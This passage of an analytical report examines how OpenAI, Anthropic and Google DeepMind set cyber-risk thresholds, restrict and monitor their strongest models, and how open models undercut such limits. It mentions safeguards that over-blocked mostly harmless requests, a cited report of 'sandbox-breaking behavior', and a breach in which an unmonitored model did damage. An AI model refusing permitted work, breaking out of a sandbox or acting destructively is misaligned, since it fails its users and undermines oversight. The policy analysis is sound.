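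The Hugging Face breach exposed a different weakness in the system, since a model can evidently do real damage before its developer puts it in the top category. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model above High. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the model responsible, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

OpenAI's newer monitoring depends less on getting the rating right. It looks for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour, so it could catch a model using a leaked password as well as one using a zero-day. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. It covers only OpenAI's own models, so it can't protect against attackers who use another company's.

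### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, and provides for outside review. Anthropic published four earlier versions between February and May.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, and defined this as the ability to automate or greatly improve sophisticated, destructive attacks. Its examples were new chains of zero-days and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. A program that tries leaked passwords on thousands of small firms wouldn't fit that description well. The policy also suggested tiered access, which Anthropic has since introduced.

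Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, once had a threshold much closer to the commodity route. Its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 included a level for models able to fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. The September 2025 version instead used a level for models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

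| Rule | Does it require zero-days? | Does it cover automated attacks? | Would mass use of commodity weaknesses cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | No, they are one way to reach it | Yes, against reasonably hardened targets | Arguably, but not on OpenAI's narrower reading |
| OpenAI, Critical | No, a novel attack strategy also counts | Yes, if the strategy is new and the target hardened | No |
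| Anthropic, October 2024 (no formal threshold) | No, they are an example | Yes, if sophisticated | Probably not |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 autonomy level | No | Yes, against weakly defended organisations | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | Only if the attacks have a high impact | Only if the added harm is severe |

AI developers can reasonably set their highest thresholds at the ability to develop new exploits. Language models could help with simple attacks years ago, so a threshold low enough to catch those would apply to almost every useful model and wouldn't help a developer identify which ones need extra care. The drawback is that a model's rating is a poor measure of how much everyday crime the model could make cheaper.

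### Who gets the strongest models?

Anthropic sells one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for their field.

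Anthropic introduced this arrangement with version 5 of the models in June 2026, when fewer than 5% of sessions triggered Fable's safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as before. If Anthropic is right, most of the requests Fable no longer blocks were probably harmless.

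OpenAI restricts Astra in a similar way. A small group of testers gets access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and other defenders get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

These limits also hinder defenders. OpenAI has acknowledged that they will prevent some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A browser maker looking for obscure memory flaws probably loses the most without special access. Finding a missing login doesn't take an exceptional model, so the retailer with the forgotten test server loses much less, and keeping Mythos away from criminals does little to protect that server.

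### Where restrictions run out

The NCSC's November post, which Martin covers, describes attackers who mostly used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Once someone has downloaded an open model, its developer can't take it back. A model used through resold access still runs on the commercial provider's servers, so the provider can monitor that access and shut it off.

Judging by those attacks, open models are already good enough to exploit commodity weaknesses, and Anyday's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that they can help with some newly patched flaws. Open models have done much worse against whole networks, as Kimi K3's results on AISI's range showed. Restricting the strongest models therefore mainly denies attackers the abilities needed to find new flaws or break into hardened networks.

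How much a restriction achieves depends on whether attackers have a substitute. Let *m* be the share of attacks that use a restricted or monitored model, *b* the share of those that the developer blocks, and *s* the share of blocked attackers who carry out the attack anyway with another model. The developer then prevents a share of all attacks equal to

*m* × *b* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose that *m* is 60% and *b* is 50%. If 80% of blocked attackers can switch, as might happen with simple attacks, the developer prevents 6% of attacks. If only 10% can switch, because no open model is good enough for a novel attack, it prevents 27%. These figures are invented, but they show why the same safeguards could be more than four times as effective against novel attacks as against simple ones.

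#### Does monitoring also catch ordinary crime?

Developers monitor accounts for misuse as well as withholding their best models. A provider can see patterns across an account's activity that a single request wouldn't reveal, even when no new exploit is involved. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign on its own service, and its study of 832 accounts covered people it had caught misusing its models, often for ordinary tasks such as writing malware.

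OpenAI combines model refusals with automated checks and later investigations of suspicious accounts. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of high-risk users to include more context. These measures can stop both inexperienced and skilled criminals.

Bans can be worthwhile even if many offenders move to another model. They slow attackers down, and an investigation may lead to a warning for victims. Banning a reseller may also cut off many customers at once. The strongest reason to doubt that bans reduce commodity attacks is that nobody knows how many banned users stop, and a provider can't count attacks that people run elsewhere.

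#### Is a delay long enough to help?

Restrictions can also give defenders more time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI could give defenders an advantage. During that time, they can use the best models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become widely available.

AISI estimates that open models lag by four to six months. At the patching speed assumed earlier, about 91% of systems would have a fix after five months, which would be a substantial benefit, but only if the fix existed at the start. Maintainers had fixed just 12% of the flaws reported through Anthropic's scanning by November, so for many flaws, open models could catch up before customers have a fix to install.

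Keeping Astra or Mythos restricted for longer helps least with commodity weaknesses, because attackers already have models that can exploit them. A company can still close an open server before an agent finds it, but the longer restriction won't give the company much more time.

#### What happens when open models catch up?

If the lag stayed the same, an open model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and March 2027, though AISI's estimate is not a forecast. Attackers could then pursue novel attack paths without passing any company's checks, although defenders would also have better open models.

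This weakens the case for relying on restrictions, but each new one can still delay attackers' access to abilities that open models don't yet have. Older restrictions can lose their value, as those on exploiting commodity weaknesses already have.

OpenAI wants governments to set security requirements for companies that host and run AI models, as well as those that develop them. Such rules could affect attackers who rent an open model from a hosting company, but they would have less effect on groups that run one on hijacked computers, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing.
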